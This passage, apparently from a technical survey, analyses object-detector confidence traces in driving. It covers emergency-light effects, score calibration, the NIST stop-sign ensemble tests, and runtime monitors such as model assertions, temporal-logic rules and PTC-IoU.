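Weitzhandler's *Autonomous cars* describes the earlier version for general readers. In that version, a classifier first checked whether the frame contained an emergency light and sent the frame to a specially trained detector only if it did. That version raised the average score by 0.27 and narrowed the range by 0.19. Press reports often quote results from the earlier version, which do not apply to the second.

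Footage of emergency lights at night is scarce, so the researchers made training images. They took about 27,500 night-time pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and added red or blue glare at random positions. They also tried adding the lights with a neural network, but the table below covers only the detectors trained with random glare. The test footage is from YouTube and shows real emergency vehicles.

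| Detector | Version | Mean score | Lowest score | Range | Above 0.5 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | original | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 51% | 24% |
| YOLOv3 | retrained | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 89% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | retrained, with denoiser | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 100% | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | original | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | retrained | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 91% | 62% |
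| Faster R-CNN | retrained, with denoiser | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 95% | 61% |
| SSD | original | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 47% | 23% |
| SSD | retrained | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 27% | 11% |
| SSD | retrained, with denoiser | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 56% | 21% |

At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3 improved the most, with the share of scores that pass rising from about half to all. At 0.8, the share fell from 24% to 7%. The repair moved most scores into a narrow band between about 0.6 and 0.8, which removed the deep dips but also most of the high scores. A carmaker that used a threshold of 0.8 would fail to detect the car more often after installing the repair, unless it also lowered the threshold.

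For Faster R-CNN, nearly all the gain came from retraining. Adding the denoiser raised the mean by only 0.01 and slightly widened the range. SSD's mean rose from 0.49 to 0.56, but its range also grew, and retraining without the denoiser made SSD clearly worse. The researchers state that their headline figures, an average gain of 0.20 in the mean score and a reduction of 0.33 in the range, cover only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. With SSD included, the averages would be about 0.15 and 0.20.

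The denoiser was trained partly on images from the same YouTube collection as the test footage. If frames from one video ended up in both the training and test images, the results would look better than they should.

The reported speed also excludes the original detector, which is part of the complete procedure. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the denoiser and the retrained YOLOv3 took 26 milliseconds per frame, or 38 frames a second. The original detector needs about another 21 milliseconds, so running everything in sequence would take about 47 milliseconds per frame, or 21 frames a second. Running the two detectors in parallel could avoid the delay but would need more hardware.

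### Higher scores and false positives

Feldman and colleagues judged the repair by the mean, lowest and highest scores, the range, and the share of scores above four thresholds. None of these measures reflects false positives. A program that added 0.2 to every score, up to a maximum of 1, would improve the mean, the lowest score and the share above each threshold without detecting cars any more accurately.

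Caracetamol could produce more false positives than the original detector. It keeps all of the original's output, including its false positives, so as not to lose any detections, and the retrained detector can add more. For instance, the retrained detector might have learned to report a car wherever it detects the remains of a flare. Placing the artificial glare at random during training should discourage this, because most of the glare was not on a car, but only a test would show whether it worked.

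An easy way to run such a test would be to put the same flashing lamp on a tripod beside an empty road, film it at night, and count the cars that the original and repaired detectors report. Measuring average precision on ordinary night-time footage would also help, since a vehicle spends far more time passing street lamps and shop signs than passing ambulances.

### Replies and the missing crash footage

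The researchers sent their findings to Tesla, the five dashcam makers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An NHTSA spokesperson told WIRED, in an article Ben-Gurion University reposted as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, that the agency knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla and the dashcam makers did not answer WIRED's questions.

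NHTSA's statement supports the concern that driving systems can respond badly near flashing lights, but it doesn't support the explanation. This could happen because the detector stopped detecting the car, because the tracker deleted the car's track, or because the braking software did not respond to a car that both had reported. The agency did not say which of these happened, or in whose vehicles.

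The researchers acknowledge that they had no footage or internal records from the 16 collisions and could not explain why radar had failed to prevent them. They mostly filmed stationary cars, and although one camera belonged to a Tesla, the scores came from public detectors, not Tesla's software. On the web page for the first version, Feldman, Shams and colleagues write "We do not know" in answer to the question of whether the effect caused the collisions. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that he did not know whether the vulnerability still existed.

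The Autopian told readers that cars with systems like Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise can suffer these "digital epileptic seizures", although the researchers had tested neither system. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved in the work, thought the research was sound and compared the effect to a person being briefly blinded by emergency lights.

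In July 2026, NHTSA raised a similar problem with the developers of driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says that some of these vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The complaint concerns automated driving rather than driver assistance, and it covers vehicles that fail to respond to a warning as well as those that fail to detect an obstacle. It does not confirm the PaniCar mechanism, because a vehicle could detect every parked fire engine and still fail to keep away.

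As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the PaniCar experiments, and a transport institute at the University of California, Irvine, still lists the work as a preprint. The four detectors tested are also getting old, and nobody seems to have published the same lights-off and lights-on comparison for a recent transformer detector, or for a vehicle approaching the flashing lights at speed.

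## Comparing traces from different detectors

When two detectors each give a box a score of 0.8, one might be right nine times in ten and the other only half the time. Plotting several detectors' traces on the same axes, as the emergency-light study did with four, shows which disturbances they share. But it doesn't show which detector is more reliable unless someone has first measured how often each one's boxes are right at a given score.

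### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the agreement between scores and results, researchers run the detector on labelled images, sort its boxes into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the precision. The usual summary is the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE:

D-ECE = sum over bins of (n_j / N) × |average score_j − precision_j|

Here n_j is the number of boxes in bin j and N is the total. Suppose two detectors each report 100 boxes with the same scores but different results:

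| Scores | Boxes | Average score | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Detector A's error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. Detector B's is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.23, or 23 points on the percentage scale that many papers use. A box scoring about 0.6 is twice as likely to be correct if it comes from A as it is if it comes from B.

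A poor detector can still have a low error. If 70% of its boxes are correct and it gives every box a score of 0.7, its error is zero, but its traces are flat lines that carry no information. The formula also covers only the boxes the detector reports, so a detector that misses half the cars can still have an error of zero.

The error also depends on which boxes researchers count. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, criticised the common practice of counting boxes that score at least 0.30, whatever the detector. Of the five detectors they plotted, RS R-CNN had the highest error with a cut-off of 0.30 and the lowest with 0.70. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared drone images, also lists among the drawbacks of D-ECE that it is sensitive to the cut-off and leaves out missed objects.

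### How far the scores are off

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them in bad weather. They found the following calibration errors, in points:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
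| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that YOLO's scores stay reliable in bad weather. Their figures look too good, though, because all three YOLO models have a lower calibration error at night than on a clear day, even though their mAP falls by more than half. The paper gives no minimum score for the boxes it counted, and many near-zero boxes could explain the result. If 9,000 boxes score about 0.01 and are nearly all wrong, their error is about 1 point. Another 1,000 boxes, the ones that matter for a trace, could be off by 20 points, and the overall error would still be only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 points.

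The DETR figures may reflect the training more than the type of detector. DETR's mAP in clear weather was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, which suggests that the training went badly. Training can greatly affect calibration. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes for four times as long as usual, with larger images, its D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9 points.

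Faster R-CNN's mAP did not fall in fog, but its calibration error rose by 4 points, so a detector's confidence scores can become less reliable even when its accuracy holds. The bad-weather images came from a different collection, ACDC, so the change of camera and place may have contributed as much to the rise as the fog.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on everyday photographs from COCO. Their stricter measure compares each score with the box's IoU and treats the IoU of a false positive as zero. A correct box that scores 0.95 but has an IoU of 0.80 therefore counts as 15 points overconfident. The detectors' errors ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 points, with Faster R-CNN at 27.0, so even the best detector's scores were an imprecise guide to box quality.

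### Correcting the scores, and taking them elsewhere

Researchers can correct a finished detector's scores without retraining it. They run it on labelled images that it has not seen and fit a function that converts each raw score into a better one. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, a and b:

corrected score = sigmoid(a × z + b)

where z is the raw number that the sigmoid would turn into the original score. With a = 1 and b = −1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.60, and 0.5 becomes 0.27. Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that never goes down as the raw score rises. With isotonic regression, Kuzucu and colleagues reduced the errors of their 14 detectors to between 6.7 and 8.9 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

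How well the correction works depends on the images used to fit it. Without correction, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 12.8 points on COCO. A correction fitted on other COCO images cut this to 1.3, but one fitted on a different photo collection raised it to 14.2.

Kuzucu and colleagues also fitted corrections on ordinary images and tested them under changed conditions. These results are for Deformable DETR, using the stricter measure:

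| Test images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes street scenes | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| The same scenes with artificial fog | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| The same scenes with other artificial damage | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| COCO photographs | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Similar objects from another photo collection | 16.4 | 17.2 |

The correction still worked well in the fog, but this fog was computer-generated and added to pictures of the same streets, so nothing else changed. On the last set, which has real differences in content, the correction made the error slightly worse. It also can't restore accuracy. In the fog, the detector's combined error for misses, false positives and badly placed boxes rose from 56.8 to 69.5, even though its scores stayed almost as well calibrated as before.

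A change of city can raise a detector's calibration error more than a change of weather. In *Cal-DETR* (2023), a detector trained on Cityscapes had a D-ECE of 12.6 points on Cityscapes, 14.6 in artificial fog and 24.5 on BDD100K, which shows American roads. Its confidence scores had already been corrected by temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling without the b term. According to Kuzucu and colleagues, studies of this kind fitted the correction on BDD100K images, so fitting it on a different dataset can't explain the high error there.

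*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, says that calibration often breaks down there and is difficult to repair without new labels. It also says that the errors can vary with an object's class and size. An approaching car grows in the image over the course of a trace, so a correction that is right on average might be wrong in one direction at 100 m and in the other at 10 m. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) lets the correction depend on the position and size of the box, but this divides the data into many more groups. The ACDC fog images contain only 23 labelled buses, far too few to calibrate bus scores at several distances.

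### A fair comparison

The detectors should process the same frames and follow the same object, with the same rule for linking boxes. If one trace links boxes using labels and another uses a tracker, the same event could appear as a gap in the first and an identity switch in the second. The detectors also need comparable thresholds, since a shared threshold favours whichever detector gives higher scores, as in the rain benchmark.

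Researchers can set each detector's threshold so that they all produce the same number of false positives per frame on undisturbed video. This is a cleaner basis for comparison than equal precision, as Mao and colleagues argued for their delay measure. The thresholds should then stay fixed for the disturbed video, as they would in a car.

Suppose two detectors follow the same car, first in clear weather and then in rain:

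| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in clear weather | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Usual variation (standard deviation) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Score in the rain | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Threshold for one false positive per 100 frames | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With a shared threshold of 0.5, A still detects the car in the rain but B does not. With matched thresholds, B detects it and A does not. The baselines support the matched-threshold result, because A's score has dropped by ten times its usual variation and B's by only one and a half times.

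Matched thresholds also make calibration less important. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores moves the threshold along with them, so the gaps stay in the same frames. Calibration still matters for comparing the depth of two dips or averaging scores from several detectors.

Matching detectors by miss rate would be a poor choice, because the comparison is meant to reveal misses. It can also require thresholds that produce far too many false positives. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* adjusted YOLOv8x's threshold in each condition so that it missed no more than about 20% of the objects. This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false positives per image on a set of bad-weather photographs, but between 43 and 117 on night images from BDD100K. With the clear-day threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night.

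Counting false positives requires a lot of video. At one false positive per 100 frames, 3,000 frames contain only about 30, and many of those may be the same shop sign in consecutive frames.

### Five detectors approach a stop sign

The largest published comparison of this kind comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Five detectors, all trained on COCO photographs, processed the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR.

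At each distance, the researchers took the mean of the five scores and their standard deviation, the ensemble spread. They required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and to stay there. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, this gives 25.84 m. The tests use 25.55 m.

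The first set of tests had 972 scenarios. It combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction (3⁵ = 243 combinations) with four situations at the sign. The sign was either in plain view, slightly hidden by a parked ambulance, more hidden by the ambulance, or hard to pick out against a fire engine behind it. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with more extreme weather and further obstacles, such as trees, poles, graffiti and printed patches designed to confuse detectors.

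This design is good for comparing traces because every detector receives the same frames, and in the first set each obstructed approach has an exact counterpart with the same weather and a clear view of the sign. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most, though the published charts for this show only YOLOv8.

In an unobstructed approach in good weather, the mean passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising, while the spread narrowed. The researchers say that a significant portion of all the scenarios went this well, but they give no count. They then describe eight failures in detail, including these four:

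| Experiment | Conditions | Mean at 25.55 m | Closer to the sign | Lasting recovery above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | clear weather, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | large spread from 25.55 to 10.55 m | below 13.55 m |
| 325 | rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 0.68 at 16.55 m, 0.55 at 13.55 m | about 12.55 m |
| 156 | heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | above 0.75 at 19.55 m, then well below | about 8 m |
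| 438 | clear weather, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | 0.70 at 22.55 m, 0.60 at 19.55 m, 0.42 at 16.55 m | about 8 m |

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 m during a one-second reaction time. In experiment 117, it would reach the sign just as it began to brake. In the last two experiments, if it waited for a lasting recovery, it would pass the sign before it began to brake.

The scores in Experiments 117 and 325 may partly reflect what was visible rather than how well the detectors worked. If the ambulance hid nearly all of the sign at 25 m, zero was the correct score. Reporting how much of the sign was visible at each distance would settle this. In Experiment 438, nothing blocked the view, but the scores still rose and fell several times.

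### Two runs with a real car

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a test car towards a real stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. A human controlled the car both times.

In the first run, at 10 mph, mean confidence passed 0.75 about 28 m from the sign and mostly stayed above it until about 12 m. At around 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and the spread grew sharply. It rose back above 0.75 at about 7 m, just before the 6 m stopping distance. In the second run, at 25 mph, mean confidence stayed near zero from 39 m down to the stopping distance of about 19 m, with almost no spread. It didn't pass 0.75 until just before 13 m.

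These runs confirm that real footage can produce both a sudden drop and a late detection. They can't show that speed caused the difference, because the person may have hidden more of the sign in the second run and there was no baseline run without the person. The researchers call this validation qualitative.

### The cut-off, the pass mark and the wet road

The software counts scores below its cut-off of 0.20 as zero, so small changes around 0.20 can look like serious disagreement between detectors. Suppose all five detectors score 0.21 and one drops to 0.19. The mean should fall by 0.02 / 5 = 0.004, but the cut-off makes it fall by 0.21 / 5 = 0.042. The spread should rise from 0 to 0.008, but with the cut-off it rises to 0.084.

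The cut-off has less influence near the pass mark. In experiment 156, a mean of 0.70 requires five scores that add up to 3.5, so at least four of them must be above zero. The cut-off can therefore have removed at most one score below 0.20. Restoring it would raise the mean to less than 0.74, and the approach would still fail.

It fails narrowly, however, and the threshold of 0.75 is partly a matter of choice. With a mean of 0.70, at least three of the five detectors scored above 0.5, the threshold in many other studies. Vassilev and colleagues chose 0.75 because other researchers commonly use 0.70 to 0.80, and because it should reduce false positives. Every one of their scenarios contained a stop sign, so they can't test whether it does reduce false positives.

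Averaging uncorrected scores is a bigger problem. If one detector never gives a stop sign more than 0.60, the other four must average 0.79 to reach the pass mark. If one misses the sign completely, they must average 0.94. Part of the spread may also come from differences in scale. Three detectors at 0.99 and two at 0.80 have a spread of 0.09, even if those are the scores they each give to a perfectly visible sign.

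Other ways of combining detectors have similar problems. *MoCaE* (Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues, 2023) merged the boxes of several ready-made detectors and found that this often lowered accuracy. The most confident detector dominated the result, which *MoCaE* attributes to miscalibration. Calibrating each detector's scores first, or counting how many detectors are above their own matched thresholds, would make the NIST results easier to interpret.

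The test is too lenient in rain because it keeps the stopping distance at 25.55 m, even when the rain is heavy. The researchers' own formula gives 50.7 m for a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A simulated approach in the rain could therefore pass when a real car would need to start reacting at twice the distance.

### When all the detectors agree

In experiment 438, the mean was about 0.65 between 43.55 and 34.55 m, with a large spread. By 31.55 m, it had dropped to about 0.15 and the spread had narrowed. The detectors agreed more closely because most or all of them were now missing the sign.

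If the mean was exactly 0.15, the five scores added up to 0.75. With the cut-off at 0.20, at most three detectors can have scored above zero. One detector at 0.75 and four at zero would give a spread of 0.30, while three at 0.25 and two at zero would give 0.12. The narrow spread fits the second pattern better. Publishing the five separate traces would show which pattern occurred.

A low mean also limits how large the spread can be. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation cannot exceed the square root of m × (1 − m). The limit is 0.48 for a mean of 0.65, 0.36 for a mean of 0.15, and 0.14 for a mean of 0.02. Some narrowing is therefore inevitable as the scores approach zero, so a small spread is reassuring only if the mean is high.

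Disagreement between detectors is more informative than agreement. If two detectors report a sign at 0.9 and three report nothing, some of them must be wrong, though the scores alone don't identify which. Agreement on a high score usually means that the object is there, but all the detectors could also give a high score to a picture of a stop sign. Agreement on a low score could mean that there is no object or that every detector missed it. Vassilev and colleagues could recognise a shared miss because they had put the sign there themselves.

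Correcting the scores would not solve this. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors score the boxes they report and give no probability that the rest of the image is empty. So when five detectors report no box, their traces do not provide five measurements of an empty road. The researchers tried to derive such a probability from the scores of Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. Platt scaling reduced the error from 99 points to 0.2 for regions of one size, but for regions of other sizes the error was about as large as before.

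Detectors also tend to fail together. If five detectors each missed the sign in 10% of frames, independently, all five would miss it in only 1 frame in 100,000, or about once an hour at 30 frames a second. If they all missed it in the same frames, that would be three frames a second. The NIST detectors process the same camera image and were trained on the same photographs. Two are successive versions of YOLO, and the other three are DETR-type detectors.

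Shared dips can still help locate a cause. When every trace dips in the same frames, as all four did in time with the emergency lights, the likely cause is in the scene or the camera. A dip in only one trace suggests a problem with that detector. Researchers can assess how much a group of detectors adds by comparing how often all of them miss an object with the rate expected if they failed independently. If five detectors each miss a sign in 10% of frames, independent failures would make all five miss it together in only 0.001%. If they all miss it together in 4%, a sixth detector trained on the same photographs would probably add very little.

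## Turning a trace into an alarm while driving

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a perception system's output while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when that output looks wrong. The frames have no labels during driving, so if a car's trace goes blank, the detector may have missed the car, or the car may have turned off or passed behind a lorry. The monitor has to decide from the last few frames, without the later ones that would show what happened.

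An alarm may have only a few frames in which to be useful. In a scenario from Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second and 40 km/h, the values they use elsewhere in the same calculation, those 14 frames last 1.4 seconds and the vehicle covers 15.6 m, so an alarm in the thirteenth frame would be correct but too late to help.

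### False alarms per hour

The simplest alarm sounds whenever a tracked object's score falls below the detection threshold. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so an alarm that sounds falsely in 0.1% of frames does so 108 times an hour, or nearly twice a minute. If the 0.1% applies to each object separately and ten objects are in view, there are over a thousand false alarms an hour.

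One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for three bad frames in a row. The third arrives a tenth of a second after the last good frame, by which time a vehicle at 48 km/h has travelled 1.3 m. Neighbouring frames share the same blur, glare and distance, so a wrong frame makes another one more likely. If their errors were independent, this rule would produce only one false alarm in about 9,000 hours. In the table, the overall error rate stays at 0.1% and only the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another varies.

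| Chance that the next frame is wrong too | Separate runs of wrong frames per hour | Runs of at least three frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 108 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 86 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 54 | 13.5 |
| 80% | 22 | 13.8 |

If each wrong frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, wrong frames come in runs of five on average, or about 22 runs an hour. Of these, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% reach a third frame. Getting below one false alarm an hour would mean waiting for 15 bad frames in a row, which takes half a second, or 6.7 m of driving. The actual chance differs between detectors and cameras, but a few hours of undisturbed video is enough to measure it.

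Dangerous failures are also rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose the detector loses a car dangerously once in ten hours and the monitor always catches it. At 13.8 false alarms an hour, the driver would still get about 138 false alarms for every correct one.

### A hand-written check for flicker

Programmers have long put assertions in their code, lines that check a condition that should always hold. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, apply the idea to the output of neural networks. A model assertion is a function that returns zero if it finds nothing wrong and a higher number for a more serious problem. Their check for flicker works in three steps:

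1. Link the boxes in successive frames and give each object an identity.
2. Note every change between "present" and "absent".
3. Report an error if an object changes more than once within T seconds.

The check allows a car's status to change once, from undetected to detected, as it drives into view. It reports a car that disappears and returns within T seconds, because that car's status changes twice. The check takes 18 lines of code, or 60 with its helper functions. It uses the confidence score only to decide which boxes count as detections, so it treats a box scored 0.51 the same as one scored 0.99.

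The researchers ran SSD on night-time video from a traffic camera and inspected 50 of the flagged cases, chosen at random. The detector had made an error in 96% of them, and the remaining 4% were errors in linking the boxes. With a sample of 50, the true precision could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, but the result is still very good for so short a program. A similar check for objects that appear only briefly reached 88% precision.

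Those figures measure how often an alarm was right, but not how many of the detector's errors the check missed or how many alarms it raised per hour. The camera was also fixed in place, which makes linking detections across frames easier than from a moving car. Kang and colleagues tested other assertions on nuScenes, a driving dataset, but left out the flicker check because two frames a second were too few for it.

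A more basic drawback for a moving vehicle is timing. A car's disappearance is only one change, and the second comes when the car returns, so the check reports the gap just as the detector recovers from it. If the car doesn't return within T seconds, the check reports nothing. This timing hardly matters for cleaning up recordings. Kang and colleagues filled such gaps with boxes inferred from the surrounding frames and trained SSD on the corrected video, which raised its mAP from 34.4 to 49.9 without any human labelling.

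Their most useful finding for confidence traces is that some errors have high confidence scores. Among the ten highest-scoring errors for each assertion, some were as high as the 94th percentile of all the boxes in the video. A missing box has no score, so for flicker they used the average score of the boxes around the gap. If a trace reads 0.93, blank, 0.94, an alarm that checks only for low scores among the reported boxes will miss the error. These were the ten most extreme cases for each assertion, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they are reason enough to make any trace-based alarm treat a blank as an event in itself.

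### Rules in temporal logic

A programmer can write a check like this in any way that works, or more strictly in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at different times. Software can build the monitor automatically from such statements. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) extends temporal logic for object detectors, so that a rule can refer to every object in a frame, its class and score, and the time when it had them.

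Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that checks rules of this kind frame by frame. One of their rules is about consistent detection:

for every object now in view, if its score is above 0.8 and its box is away from the edges of the image, then the same object was in the previous frame with a score above 0.7

The condition about the edges prevents alarms for objects that are entering or leaving the picture. The rule is meant to catch detectors that lose an object or suddenly score it low. But it looks backwards from a high score, so it can't catch a drop when the drop happens. A rule that looks forwards can:

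for every object, if its score is above 0.8, then in every frame of the next 0.1 seconds the same object is present with a score above 0.7

Here are both rules applied to a cyclist in the middle of the picture who scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three consecutive frames:

| Frame | Score | Backward rule | Forward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | nothing to check | nothing to check |
| 2 | 0.90 | broken, because 0.70 is not above 0.7 | starts checking the frames that follow |
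| 3 | 0.64 | nothing to check | broken, because 0.64 is below 0.7 |

The backward rule raises an alarm when the score improves but not when it falls, and it would have raised none if the first frame had scored 0.71. The forward rule raises an alarm as soon as the score drops. That alarm may be unnecessary, since software with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept the cyclist in all three frames. Changing the forward rule's lower limit from 0.7 to 0.5 would match that threshold and remove the alarm.

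The backward rule also flags anything that first appears with a high score away from the edges of the frame, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van and scores 0.85 immediately. Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated two scenes in CARLA, one with a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly crosses and one with a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset. They ran YOLO with a tracker in both, and reported how long the monitor took but not how often its alarms were right. Checking the consistency rule took about 0.007 milliseconds with two objects and 0.54 with ten. Both times are negligible compared with the 33 milliseconds between frames, though the time rises steeply with the number of objects.

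*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL with statements about space, for instance that a car's boxes in successive frames must overlap. The resulting language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), can also express requirements that don't involve confidence scores, such as that a new object must get a class within a second and keep it until it disappears. The SqueezeDet detector breaks this rule in a six-frame clip from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, when it changes a cyclist's label to pedestrian in the third frame. If that rule is too strict, an engineer can require the right class in four frames out of five.

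A class that keeps changing can be as serious as a gap in the trace. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, the sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system did not settle on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. An alarm that tracked only the highest score at that spot, whatever the class, might not have gone off.

Their software checks recordings after the drive, so it is a testing tool and not yet an alarm. It also relies on the tracker to give every object a unique identity. That is a large assumption for rules about dropouts, because a tracker is most likely to change an object's identity after a dropout. The engineer still has to choose values such as 0.8, 0.7 or 0.1 seconds, and even a precise logical rule will consistently raise false alarms if those values are badly chosen.

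### Agreement between neighbouring frames

The PTC-IoU method of Geng and colleagues replaces pass-or-fail rules with a number for each frame. The main part of it measures how much of the detector's confidence carries over from the previous frame. For every matched pair of boxes, take the smaller of the two scores and call the sum C. Add up all scores in the previous frame (S₁) and in the current one (S₂). Then

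persistence = C / (S₁ + S₂ − C)

Suppose the detector scores two cars at 0.9 and 0.8, then finds only the first one in the next frame, at 0.7. C is 0.7, S₁ is 1.7 and S₂ is 0.7, so the persistence is 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.41. If the second car had stayed at 0.8, C and S₂ would both be 1.5 and the persistence would be 1.5 / 1.7 = 0.88. This method uses the scores more fully than any other in this section, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the persistence and losing a car completely lowers it much more.

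The measure's weakness is that it drops only at the start and end of a gap in detection, however long the gap lasts. In the example, if the second car is still missing one frame later and the first stays at 0.7, then C, S₁ and S₂ are all 0.7 and the persistence returns to its maximum of 1, although the detector is still missing a car. It drops to 0.41 again only when the second car returns at its original score and the first goes back to 0.9. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors can score highly.

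The effect of losing an object also depends on how many are in view. With ten cars at 0.9 each, losing one lowers the persistence only to 0.90, about as much as a small drop in confidence for one of two cars. A single lost car in heavy traffic would therefore be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation. A car that drives out of view also has the same effect as one that the detector drops.

The full PTC-IoU score multiplies persistence by two other values between 0 and 1, the clarity of the matches between boxes and the plausibility of the boxes' movement. The plausibility value compares each box the detector reports with a prediction made by repeating the object's last movement. A frame with a persistence of 0.41, a clarity of 0.75 and a plausibility of 0.69 scores 0.21.

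Nobody has tested this score directly as an alarm. Geng and colleagues used it to choose which frames a small roadside computer should send to a stronger detector, with a budget of 30% of the frames. A better choice of frames gives a higher AP for the combined output:

| Video | Small detector only | Random 30% | Chosen by PTC-IoU | Best learned method | Stronger detector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
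| Roadside cameras | 0.636 | 0.670 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.748 |
| Aerial views of traffic | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.336 |
| Pedestrians in crowds | 0.254 | 0.290 | 0.313 | 0.326 | 0.380 |

On the roadside video, sending random frames gains 0.034, and choosing them by PTC-IoU adds another 0.010, so the score carries only a little information about which frames are bad. It performs nearly as well as the learned methods and takes 2.2 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 10.3 for those that need the graphics processor.

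Driving is harder than this test in two ways. The software ranked all the frames of a test set before choosing the worst 30%, whereas a monitor in a car has to judge each frame against a fixed limit as it arrives. A car's camera also moves fast, and Geng and colleagues attribute partly to fast camera movement the fact that PTC-IoU fell further behind the best learned method on the aerial video.

### Predicting accuracy from the detector's internal features

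An object detector's neural network computes thousands of intermediate values before it outputs boxes and scores. These values contain information about the image that the output leaves out, including signs of objects the detector missed. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a second network to predict the detector's accuracy from these values.

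Their monitor condenses the values from every level of the detector for ten consecutive frames and stacks the results. It uses the stack to predict which of five bands the detector's mAP over those frames falls into, and it raises an alarm if the prediction is below 0.4. The researchers used ten frames because mAP can jump between two nearly identical frames, so an alarm based on single frames would often be wrong. Collecting ten frames takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

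The design of the test is good. The detector learned from one set of driving images, the monitor from a second, and the test used a third, so the monitor had to cope with unfamiliar roads. The researchers set each monitor so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the good ten-frame windows, then counted how many of the bad ones it caught:

| What the monitor reads | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
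| Internal values from all levels | 88% to 92% | 88% to 95% |
| Internal values from the last level only | 27% to 51% | 23% to 71% |
| Confidence scores, box sizes and overlaps | 8% to 21% | 8% to 21% |

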